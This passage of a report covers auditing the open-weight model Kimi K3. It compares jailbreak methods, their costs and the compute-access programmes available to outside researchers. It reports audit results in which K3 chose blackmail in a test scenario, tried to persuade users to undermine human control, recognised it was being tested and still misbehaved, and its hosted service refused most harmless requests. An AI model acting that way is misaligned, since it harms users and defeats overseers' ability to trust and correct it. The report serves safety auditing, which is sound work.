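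Stronger attacks of this kind exist. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and succeeded on every harmful request they tried against circuit breaking. They also reached a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign, using a search without gradients in which a language model suggested the changes. *Claudini*'s 100% was on a different task, so the two rates don't show which approach is better. But an auditor could have shown without computing gradients that Meta-SecAlign fails.

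Attacks written by language models may work less well on the most capable targets. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with PAIR and three similar methods. The success rate fell slowly as the target's general capability approached the attacker's, and rapidly once the target was ahead. Four early Llama models were harder to break than this pattern predicts, so safety training also matters.

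Using an open-weight model to write the attacks could bring the hardware problem back. Panfilov and colleagues had to fine-tune their attacker models first because safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks. An open-weight attacker as capable as K3 would be about as large as K3, and fine-tuning it would take even more memory than attacking K3. A tester can instead pay to use a capable closed model, if the model doesn't refuse and its developer allows the work.

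Specialised training can also make an attacker stronger. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On scenarios from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, its attacks succeeded more often than GPT-5.5's and much more often than human-written ones. The paper warns that this does not make GPT-Red better than human testers in general. Outside auditors could use such an attacker over the internet if OpenAI offered it, but few could afford to train their own.

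Human testers remain a practical option. They beat automated search in tests by Nasr and colleagues, and participants in the competition broke all 13 models, including Meta-SecAlign-70B and Kimi K2. The prizes totaled $40,000, about as much as the higher estimate for a gradient-based audit of K3 alone. Panfilov and colleagues predict that people will become less effective as models overtake them, but they model a person as an attacker with a fixed test score, which leaves out much of what experienced testers do.

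These methods are hard to rank. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that published black-box attacks have been allowed very different numbers of queries to the target, so a method may look better only because it had more tries. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares attacks by the computing they use and finds prompt-based ones more efficient than optimisation-based ones. On the whole, the evidence supports trying black-box attacks first, but it does not show that they find everything a gradient search would. The attack that beat JBShield, for example, used activations that a hosted endpoint would have hidden.

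### Testing Kimi K3 through hosted endpoints

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, August 2026) shows how much a tester can learn about a model without running it themselves. Agarwal tested K3 for the organisation Anzen Research using two hosted copies. One was Moonshot AI's own service, with the model's reasoning switched on and a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. The other was the official 4-bit model on servers run by the company Together, with reasoning switched off and no such filter.

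| | Moonshot AI's service | Together's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | on | off |
| Filter on requests | yes | no |
| Blackmail in a test scenario | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the scoring |
| Score on an honesty test (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |

The blackmail rates come from 100 runs of each set-up, and the difference is too large to be chance. But the set-ups differed in both the filter and the reasoning, so the audit doesn't show which one caused the difference. The companies' software may have differed too. Running Together's copy again with reasoning switched on would have shown how much reasoning contributed. The only other clue comes from a different kind of test on Kimi K2, an older model. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on it succeeded 30% of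 the time with reasoning and 35% without, a much smaller difference.

The filter also spoiled some of the measurements. Moonshot AI's service returned empty answers to 93% of a set of biology questions, so the results reflected the filter more than the model. They are useful for judging how safe the service is, but much less so for predicting what happens when people download K3 and run it without a filter.

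K3 also recognised the blackmail test. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning transcripts, and in every one K3 wrote that it was being tested. In 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had designed the scenario. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that when a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is not strong evidence that it is safe. The paper recommends checking the activations for signs that the model distinguishes tests from real use. This requires white-box access, which some remote research services provide. But recognising the test did not always make K3 behave well. Together's copy showed awareness in 91% of the blackmail runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter.

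Agarwal tested K3 for jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts, on which it scored about the same as GPT-4o. The audit didn't use gradients or any attack that adapted to K3. FAR.AI's later results for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that a good score on fixed prompts may mean very little.

Relying on other companies also put the audit's access to models at risk. After the audit had sent OpenAI's models questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI revoked the key Agarwal was using to reach them, citing forbidden biological use. The audit's logs contain no record of answers being blocked as a result, but losing access halfway through could have ended the work.

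Hosting also limited what government testers could do. NIST published the British and American institutes' joint assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI was due to release the weights. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, which the assessment attributes to K3's hosting setup. K3's overall cyber score therefore rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and is less certain than the scores of other models. The institutes still found, without needing a jailbreak, that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits and carry out cyberattacks.

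### What each substitute can show

A single harmful answer proves that a safeguard can fail. Showing that it rarely fails takes many attempts, even in the simplest case. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

People's attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, and at that rate 61 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one successful attack. At the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, reaching the same chance takes about 600 attempts. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written versions of several published attacks failed in all 40 attempts on recent models. By the same calculation, their true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

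That limit applies only to attempts of the same kind. Forty failures with fixed texts don't show whether an attack that adapts would fail, and 10,000 failed black-box attempts don't rule out a text that only a gradient search would find. Nasr and colleagues say that no experiment can prove a defence robust.

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts from a small model, sent to a hosted copy | These texts work on the large model | Whether other texts would work, if these fail |
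| Attack methods developed on a small model | Which methods deserve time on the large model | How often they succeed there |
| Success rates measured on a small model | How safe the small model is | How safe the large one is |
| Black-box attacks on a hosted copy without filters | Users can get forbidden answers with this much effort | Whether a gradient search would find more, and whether detectors that use activations hold up |
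| Black-box attacks on a company's filtered service | How safe that service is | How safe the model is once someone downloads it |

An auditor of K3 should therefore start with the hosted copy. If the model gives harmful answers there, the auditor can report the failure without renting a cluster. Running K3 with gradients costs an estimated $10,000 to $40,000, which becomes worthwhile when the cheaper attacks fail and someone wants to claim that the safeguards work.

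## Which programmes give outside researchers computing or model access?

An outside researcher who can't pay $10,000 to $40,000 to audit Kimi K3 can apply to governments, non-profits and AI companies for help. Some programmes award GPU time, while others award credits for a service that runs models on its own machines. For gradient-based attacks, the type of award often matters more than its size.

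| What the researcher gets | Query the model | Read activations | Compute gradients to inputs | Fine-tune | Hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits to query closed models | yes | no | no | sometimes | no |
| Credits for a fine-tuning service | yes | not advertised | not advertised | yes | only the tuned ones |
| Remote white-box service | yes | yes | in principle | limited | no |
| Time on a shared GPU cluster | yes | yes | yes | yes | during the award |
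| Money for hardware | yes | yes | yes | yes | permanently |

The last two rows assume that the GPUs have enough memory for the model.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation, gives researchers in the United States access to computers, data and models from federal agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and became a longer-term programme in September 2026, when the foundation set up an operations centre. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run a single national portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply machines, but its listed tasks do not include buying GPUs.

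The machines in the programme are large enough for an audit of K3. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,360 H100s and closely related GPUs at five federally supported centres. The 32 H100s that K3 needs would be 40% of the newest GPUs at Purdue University, but only 7% of those in DeltaAI, a system in Illinois.

Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in roughly the first year of the NAIRR pilot, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. The January 2026 list includes about 3,500 Nvidia GPUs of all ages, which would supply about 31 million GPU-hours a year if they ran nonstop for NAIRR alone, and many of them have other users too. Applicants may ask for more than they need, but the gap is still large. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), from Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, argues that the real constraint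 was always the lack of a clear place to apply and get help, not the number of GPUs. That may be true for newcomers, but a better application portal won't shorten the queue for H100s.

The programme's focus areas include AI security and trust, and Dahan and colleagues give testing existing models for these qualities as an example of suitable work. The first 35 projects included research on language model safety, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

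However, applicants need an institution, so someone working alone would first have to find an organisation to apply through. The *NAIRR Program* page from the Argonne national laboratory's computing facility (ALCF) lists universities, non-profits, public agencies, and small businesses with federal grants as eligible, and rules out applications from personal email addresses.

Applicants also have to estimate how much computing they need and show that they can use it. Dahan and colleagues list a lack of experience at a similar scale among the common reasons for weak proposals. This makes it harder for a researcher who has only used one GPU to apply for 32. A newer start-up award helps by offering up to three months on one machine for testing and benchmarking, and reviewers decide on applications within two weeks.

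The main research award takes longer. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says requests received by the 15th of a month get a decision by the end of the next month, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. A researcher who applied when K3's weights came out in late July 2026 would have met the August deadline, received a decision by the end of September and started in October. FAR.AI published its tests of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in November.

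Some of the machines also suit the awkward software that large models need. Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025) describes a partnership with about 270 GPUs, mostly A100s and H100s, and access to the lowest levels of the software when an experiment requires it. That access could solve the driver problem that K3 causes on ordinary university clusters. The call for projects closed in October 2025.

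Companies also contribute to NAIRR, but their offers can change quickly. By January 2026, Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud offers, while Microsoft and others continued theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI provide access to their models, which researchers can use to run black-box tests or to have a language model write attacks, but not to compute gradients.

There is little evidence of what the programme has achieved for safety research. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024, and its *NAIRR at 2 years* gives examples, such as a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can untie knots. Neither the count nor the examples show how many recipients tested a model's safeguards, or what they would have done without the award.

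### The UK AI Research Resource

The British equivalent, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), started with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. A newer Cambridge system, Zenith, has since joined them, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn*.

The Gateway route is the most useful award for an auditor. Through its call *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to UK-based researchers from universities, companies and other organisations. They must use the time within three months, and the award includes no money. UKRI explicitly welcomes first-time users of AI supercomputers and accepts applications continuously. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, decisions come promptly.

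Larger awards are harder for auditors to get. A route with up to 20,000 GPU-hours is open only to small and medium-sized UK organisations. Another offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours for projects in priority areas such as materials, nuclear fusion and medical research. Testing whether a language model refuses harmful requests does not clearly fit any of these areas.

AIRR is the only programme in this comparison with a published evaluation by outside consultants. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises the baseline evaluation that London Economics carried out for the government. Researchers from 43 UK universities ran 414 projects. The vast majority of the users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. These opinions come from people who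 received free computing, so they are weak evidence of AIRR's effects. The summary gives no separate figure for safety research.

The evaluation found that there was enough capacity during the period it covered, but that newer allocations, especially to start-ups, were beginning to strain that capacity. The government plans to spend £1 billion expanding AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

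In a second study, the consultancy Technopolis predicts that British demand for AI computing will grow even faster. According to Salmon, it puts demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031, about a thirtyfold increase. The absolute figures are hard to believe, because meeting the current demand would require roughly four million H100s running day and night. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of this demand, which would require some 600,000 H100s, but Isambard-AI has only about 5,400 GPUs.

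The survey's finding that national facilities supply just under a third of academic use is more plausible. That share may still be too high, because the survey probably over-represented people who already used them.

### Non-profit programmes

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, runs a cluster of 256 A100s for research on the safety of machine learning. Its list of supported work includes the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues. Another listed project used fine-tuning to cut Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful requests to below 1%, on a budget of a few hundred dollars. The list shows that outside researchers with enough GPUs have used them to attack models, but not what they would have done without the cluster.

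The cluster could also hold K3. Each card has 80 GB of memory, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. K3's weights alone would take at least 20 cards, and a practical set-up would take 32, an eighth of the cluster. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the K3 audit estimated earlier would take roughly 6,000 A100-hours. That is eight days on 32 cards, or about a month if they run at a quarter of the assumed speed. The servers are linked at 1,600 gigabits per second, four times the speed of the single network adapter considered earlier, so the network should cause fewer delays.

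According to its application form, the centre is not accepting applications and had favoured professors because capacity was limited. Its description of the cluster makes one exception, for researchers with AI safety grants from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

The Foresight Institute, another Californian non-profit, offers money for people to build their own computing systems through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, on the grounds that rental prices are rising and access may become unreliable. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000. Individuals can apply, which makes this one of the few programmes open to researchers without an institution. The call closed on 31 October 2026, and review takes about three months.

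At the prices Laurent collected, $100,000 buys three or four H100s, not including a server. Those cards could run short-input attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model for years, but K3's weights need at least 20, which would cost at least $500,000. The call is also mainly for designs that others can copy, such as a cluster someone could set up at home, so an auditor who only wanted GPUs for a single project would be a poor fit.

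With remote white-box services, researchers don't each need their own machine. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which a team at Northeastern University runs with federal funding, keeps open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers use a software library called NNsight to specify which activations to read or change, and the service carries out these instructions while it runs the model. Many people can share one copy of a model this way, so they don't have to rent a whole server that sits idle while they fix a bug.

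NNsight can also compute gradients, so a gradient-based attack through such a service is possible in principle. The gradients would be easy to send, at about 5 MB per step for 20 attack tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000. The computing is a bigger problem. On a 70-billion-parameter model, at the speed assumed earlier, recording activations for 3,000 inputs of 230 tokens takes about 4 minutes, while a single 500-step GCG attack takes 64 minutes. A few auditors running such attacks could make everyone else wait. The service would also have to host the model they want to attack, which for K3 would mean reserving 16 H200s.

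### Can platform credits pay for a gradient-based attack?

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, offers the largest company award in this comparison that is specifically for testing open-weight models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's hosted fine-tuning service. The company had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

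The call invites tampering tests, including adversarial fine-tuning to remove safeguards and estimates of the worst a model can do after release. Tinker suits this work because its users choose the training data and method while the company manages the hardware, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*. The available models include DeepSeek-V3.1 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and users can download the weights they have tuned, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*. Researchers can therefore run tampering tests on models of this size from a laptop.

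The credits can't pay for ordinary GCG, an input attack, unless Thinking Machines Lab offers input gradients. Fine-tuning needs gradients only for parameters, although the Tinker servers could compute input gradients too with little extra work. The grant call describes only fine-tuning, and an earlier call, the company's *Tinker*, was for research and teaching that involves training open-weight models.

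They could still use the credits for a search that swaps tokens at random, because Tinker returns token probabilities. Testing 512 candidates of 230 tokens in each of 500 steps takes 59 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, an attack would cost $59, and the full grant would cover about 850 of the 1,800 attacks in the audit worked out earlier. If the company charged only for the 42 tokens in each candidate that the model has to process afresh, the grant would cover about 4,650 attacks. Credits could also pay for training an attacker model by reinforcement learning, which worked so well for Nasr and colleagues.

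The OpenAI (2026) Safety Fellowship gives individuals a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and mentoring from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows must produce a paper, dataset or similar output, and the priority areas include robustness and serious misuse. Fellows won't have access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can run only black-box tests on its closed models, through the API. They could run gradient-based attacks on a large open-weight model only with enough computing support, and the announcement doesn't say how much each person gets.

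OpenAI and Anthropic have also run smaller schemes that give researchers credits to query their models. These credits have the same limitation as the fellowship's API credits.

### How the terms compare

The table covers the main award in each programme. "Not stated" means that the programme's published description sets no specific rule.

| Programme | Award | Who can apply | Waiting time | Adversarial work | Publication |
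|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research award | varies, up to 12 months | US-based organisations | up to 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks | security is a focus area | researcher must publish openly |
| AIRR Gateway | up to 10,000 GPU-hours | UK-based researchers | "promptly" | not stated | not stated |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | varies | Schmidt Sciences safety grantees | not stated | yes, including GCG | not stated |
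| Foresight Institute | $30,000 to $100,000 | individuals and organisations | about 3 months after the deadline | supports independent red-teaming | researcher must release code, data and outputs |
| Thinking Machines Lab | up to $50,000 in credits | adults outside government, with some exclusions | 1 week, then up to 30 days | invites adversarial fine-tuning | company must approve work that uses its materials |
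| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | stipend, computing and API credits | individuals from a range of fields | up to 12 weeks | robustness and misuse are priorities | not stated |

Foresight's terms could cause trouble for auditors because they require grantees to release their outputs, which for an audit would include working attack texts. Delaying publication of the attacks while the developer fixes the problem helps less with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because nobody can withdraw the copies already downloaded. An auditor would need to agree in advance on which attack texts to withhold.

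### What the awards would buy

The next table shows how many 1,800-attack audits each of four awards would cover. By the earlier estimates, one audit takes about 1,250 GPU-hours on a 70-billion-parameter model. On K3 it takes about 1,860 GPU-hours at full speed, or 7,440 if the cards run at a quarter of that speed. The table converts money to GPU-hours at Nebius's October price of $5.40 per H200-hour.

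| Award | GPU-hours | Audits of a 70-billion-parameter model | Audits of K3, full speed | Audits of K3, quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | 10,000 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Four Nvidia servers for 30 days, through NAIRR | 23,040 | 18.4 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| $50,000, if paid in cash | 9,260 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| $30,000, if spent on rent | 5,560 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The UK's public Gateway award could cover a gradient-based audit of K3, one of the largest open-weight models, if the operators allow jobs of that size and kind. Isambard-AI's GPUs have 96 GB each, so K3's weights need at least 17 GPUs, and tensor parallelism raises the number to 32. The award would provide 32 GPUs for 13 days. At quarter speed, the audit would take just under 10 days, leaving about three for debugging. A first-time user could easily need longer than that to debug, but could do the early work on fewer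 GPUs or a smaller model.

The Nvidia offer in the second row would be even better, because its four eight-GPU servers would provide 32 GPUs, the number Hyperstack used for K3. But the offer may no longer exist. Granted described it as available in September 2026, while the January list showed Nvidia's cloud as paused.

The third row shows that platform credits are less flexible than cash. A researcher with $50,000 in cash could pay for a K3 audit, while the same amount in Tinker credits would pay for a great deal of fine-tuning but could not pay for an ordinary GCG attack.

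These awards would also more than cover the computing needed for most published attack research. Running the comparison by Mu and colleagues on a 70-billion-parameter model would have taken roughly 520 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of one Gateway award. UK researchers who still test only small models may therefore have reasons other than a lack of computing, or may not know about the award.

### When a developer pays

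Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) give the company power over what its grantees publish. Researchers own their results, and the company encourages publication under an open licence. But anyone whose work uses the company's materials, or even refers to the company, must first send it a copy and may not publish "until you receive our written approval". The terms set no deadline for a reply and specify no grounds for refusal.

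A grantee's test of Inkling under these terms would not be an independent audit, because the developer would know the plan beforehand from the proposal and could block the findings. An audit of Kimi K2 through Tinker would be more independent, since Thinking Machines Lab didn't build that model, but it would need the same approval.

Other terms may discourage researchers from publishing awkward results. Grantees must cover the company's costs if their work leads to a legal claim against it, while the company limits its own liability to $100. A university can negotiate a separate agreement that overrides the standard terms, but individuals have less bargaining power.

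The company may never refuse approval, because blocking a safety paper would embarrass it. The harm could come earlier, when a researcher who hopes for another grant chooses a topic less likely to upset the company. A developer that provides the only access to a model can also cut off that access, as OpenAI did when it revoked the key Agarwal was using for comparisons with K3.

NAIRR only partly solves this problem, because every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. Those organisations include companies whose models an applicant may want to test. According to Dahan and colleagues, applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the non-government partners. That makes government-funded machines the better choice for auditors.

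Developers can also pool their money and let someone else choose the projects. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme with contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. According to Granted, OpenAI gave $7.5 million, and grants in the next round should range from £50,000 to £1 million. Even the smallest grant would cover a K3 audit at quarter speed if the researcher spent most of it on GPUs. The institute and its reviewers assess the proposals, so a company can't easily punish a researcher for a particular result, though it could stop contributing.

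The AI Safety Fund works in a similar way through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research. An industry fund protects researchers less than a government programme does, because its funders share interests. They might welcome harsh tests of a foreign competitor's open-weight model more than tests of their own models.

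It is too early to judge what most of the company schemes produce. The OpenAI fellows don't finish until February 2027, and Thinking Machines Lab took applications until 25 September 2026 for projects of up to six months, according to its *Safety Research Grants*. The Alignment Project may offer the best chance of a proper evaluation. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for it, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 41 unfunded applicants on the shortlist could serve as a comparison group if someone recorded which models both groups later tested and how much computing they used.

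## What new access arrangements have been proposed, and would they work?

Most proposals for giving outsiders more access concern closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. These proposals are designed to let outsiders study a model without being able to steal it. An open-weight model's weights are already public, so the auditor's problem is finding somewhere to run it. Some of the older proposals still help with that, and a few newer ones deal with computing directly.

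### Research access without the weights

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access they needed. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that whether a project went ahead often depended on access to suitable models.

Bucknall and Trager recommend structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers researchers an interface with extra functions. Researchers could, for example, see token probabilities, fine-tune the model, keep using old versions, and get more information about the model. Only the most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive functions, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualifies.

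Bucknall and Trager left gradients and activations out of their proposed interface because the methods that used them were immature and because someone who sees enough activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. An auditor could use the interface's token probabilities to test random token swaps, but could not run GCG, which needs gradients.

In their 2024 paper on black-box audits, Casper and colleagues describe a deeper form of access called "de facto white-box". The auditor can run any calculation on the model, including a gradient-based attack, but can't copy the weights. They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, and to state in every audit what access they had.

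Because Kimi K3's weights are public, a research interface to the model could return gradients freely, and any organisation with enough GPUs could run the interface, even without Moonshot AI's help. Training data and internal test results would remain hidden unless Moonshot AI chose to share them.

Running the model would still cost money, and Bucknall and Trager warn that computing costs could discourage developers from offering a research interface. One of their interviewees' projects depended on fine-tuning, and open models were not a solution because fine-tuning the largest ones was too expensive and complicated.

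*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, argues that outside safety researchers should get the same models as company staff, partly so that they can direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards safety. Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the same model, but they still need GPUs to run it for that labour.

Recent work on secure access still focuses on closed models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders test a model. The project, based at the British defence think tank RUSI and supported by Google, did not cover open models. Two of the seven risks, theft of the model and reconstruction of its capabilities, largely disappear once anyone can download the weights. Others, such as stolen login details, would still affect a shared service for open models.

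### Protection from lawsuits and bans

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). AI companies would promise not to sue safety researchers who act in good faith, and not to close their accounts. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends safe harbours, together with a fast appeals process for researchers.

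A promise like this might have helped Agarwal, who lost access to OpenAI's models during the audit of K3. Auditors who use a closed model to write attacks on an open one also risk losing access to the closed model.

For the open model itself, however, a safe harbour for auditors would have to come mainly from the companies that rent out GPUs and host models. An auditor who runs K3 on rented GPUs depends on the cloud company, and one who queries a hosted copy depends on the host. A promise from the developer, Moonshot AI, would bind neither of them. Offering a safe harbour would be a small burden on these companies, but it would not reduce the hardware that an audit needs.

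### Access levels for the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs.

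Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter and token. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would therefore cross the threshold at

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

or 16 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion in 2024, so K3 is probably over the line.

The code leaves developers to judge what access is appropriate. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they believe match the code's standards. The levels are meant for testing dangerous capabilities, but they also determine which attacks an auditor can run.

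| Level | Access to the model | Attacks it allows | Closest equivalent for an outsider testing K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | queries and answers | human testers, automated rewriting such as PAIR | a hosted endpoint |
| AL2 | also token probabilities and fine-tuning | also random token swaps and some tampering tests | an endpoint that returns probabilities, or a fine-tuning service that supports K3 |
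| AL3 | also activations and gradients | also GCG | 16 H200s, at about $86 an hour |

An auditor without a computing cluster is limited to AL1 or AL2 access to K3, even though the model's weights are public. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible for companies now. They found no case in which outside evaluators had white-box access to a closed model, although such access had been very useful on open models.

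The levels also cover information and time. Releasing the weights gives auditors unlimited time to test the model, but not the developer's training data or internal test results, which AL3 includes. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations before release, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Time before release matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it afterwards.

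The levels do not cover computing separately. This matters less for closed models, because the developer usually runs them. For an open model, a company could offer everything in AL3 and still leave most auditors without the computing power to use it.

### Reserving public computing for safety work

Besiroglu and colleagues propose that governments direct public computing towards research that companies are unlikely to do enough of. Their priorities include scrutinising large models and improving safety and security. They don't suggest a fixed share for this research.

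Some proposals would reserve a fixed share of companies' own computing for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes an AI Futures Project proposal for a minimum share for transparent safety research, and a 2023 pledge by OpenAI to spend 20% of the computing it had secured on aligning superintelligent AI. Neither would give outsiders any GPUs, but a government could reserve a share of public machines in the same way.

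NAIRR's federally supported centres list about 1,360 H100s and closely related GPUs. If these ran all year, 1% of their time would be 119,000 GPU-hours, enough for 16 audits of K3 even at the pessimistic estimate of 7,440 GPU-hours per audit.

An administrator would have to set aside 32 connected GPUs at a single centre for about five months of the year, rather than one per cent of the GPUs all year. K3 needs 32 H100s at once, and one per cent is fewer than 14 GPUs. Auditors would also need a few GPUs beforehand to debug their programs on smaller models.

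A reserve could still go mostly to the universities that already dominate use of the national machines. Allen and Taufer point out that researchers elsewhere often have less help writing proposals. But the new NAIRR operations centre is still working out how the permanent programme will operate, so the programme's designers could still set simpler rules for audits.

Reserving computing time also gives applicants a reason to call their work safety research. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable. Audits are easier to recognise because the applicant can name a released model and commit to reporting how well its safeguards held up.

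### A shared service for gradients

Open weights would also let an organisation combine structured access with public computing. It could run K3 and let auditors submit their attack programs, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers study activations on shared GPUs. The organisation's engineers would solve the problems with drivers, networks and 4-bit backward passes once, so auditors wouldn't each have to solve them.

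Keeping 16 H200s running all year would cost about $757,000 at Nebius's October price. At a quarter of the assumed speed, an audit of K3 would take 19 days, so the service could complete about 19 audits a year at $40,000 each. An auditor who rented the same GPUs would pay the same amount for the attacks themselves.

The savings would come from the rest of the work, because auditors would no longer pay for idle GPUs while they fixed bugs or learned how to run the model.

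If the service ran only five audits a year, each would cost about $150,000, and it would be cheaper to give the five auditors money to rent computing power. The operator could instead load K3 for a few weeks, invite a group of auditors to use it, and then switch to another model.

### Should developers host or pay for audits?

*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that governments could also require developers to open widely deployed models to outside study. For open-weight models, a useful rule would have to cover hardware too, because permission to study them is not enough.

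The EU code is a partial solution. Developers who follow it must normally bring in independent external evaluators before releasing a model with systemic risk. They must give these evaluators suitable access, including gradients where appropriate, and provide time, engineering support and "adequate compute budgets". Together, these cover what a gradient-based audit needs.

Providing the hardware would not cost a large developer much. Running K3 on eight B300s for 20 business days, or four weeks, would cost about $51,000 at Nebius's prices. Running the quantized Mistral Large 4 on four B200s for the same period would cost $23,000. By comparison, a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOPs takes almost 7 million H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, and renting that much computing time would cost about $31 million.

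The duty is weaker after release. The developer must give evaluators free access to the model, but can do this by publishing the weights. Evaluators then get 1.56 TB of files for free but have to pay for the GPUs to run the model. The code also allows developers to provide hardware, but does not require it for open-weight models.

A developer can also skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. That judgment depends partly on capability scores and partly on whether the safeguards have any known differences that would materially increase the risk. If only a gradient-based attack would reveal such a difference, nobody will know about it until someone runs one.

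Many important open-weight developers have not signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Moonshot AI or Meta. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules, including by demanding access to models, on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That was about a week after K3's release. The Commission can also order a recall, but that would have little effect on an open-weight model.

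The rules may also cover fewer models in future. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 developers. They have urged the Commission to focus on the most capable models, for example by updating the computing threshold. Open-weight models that are some months behind the most capable ones could then fall outside the chapter, even though many people run them.

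### Hired auditors and independent researchers

In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the White House's announcement in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The commitment is voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, describes most efforts to manage AI risks as voluntary too.

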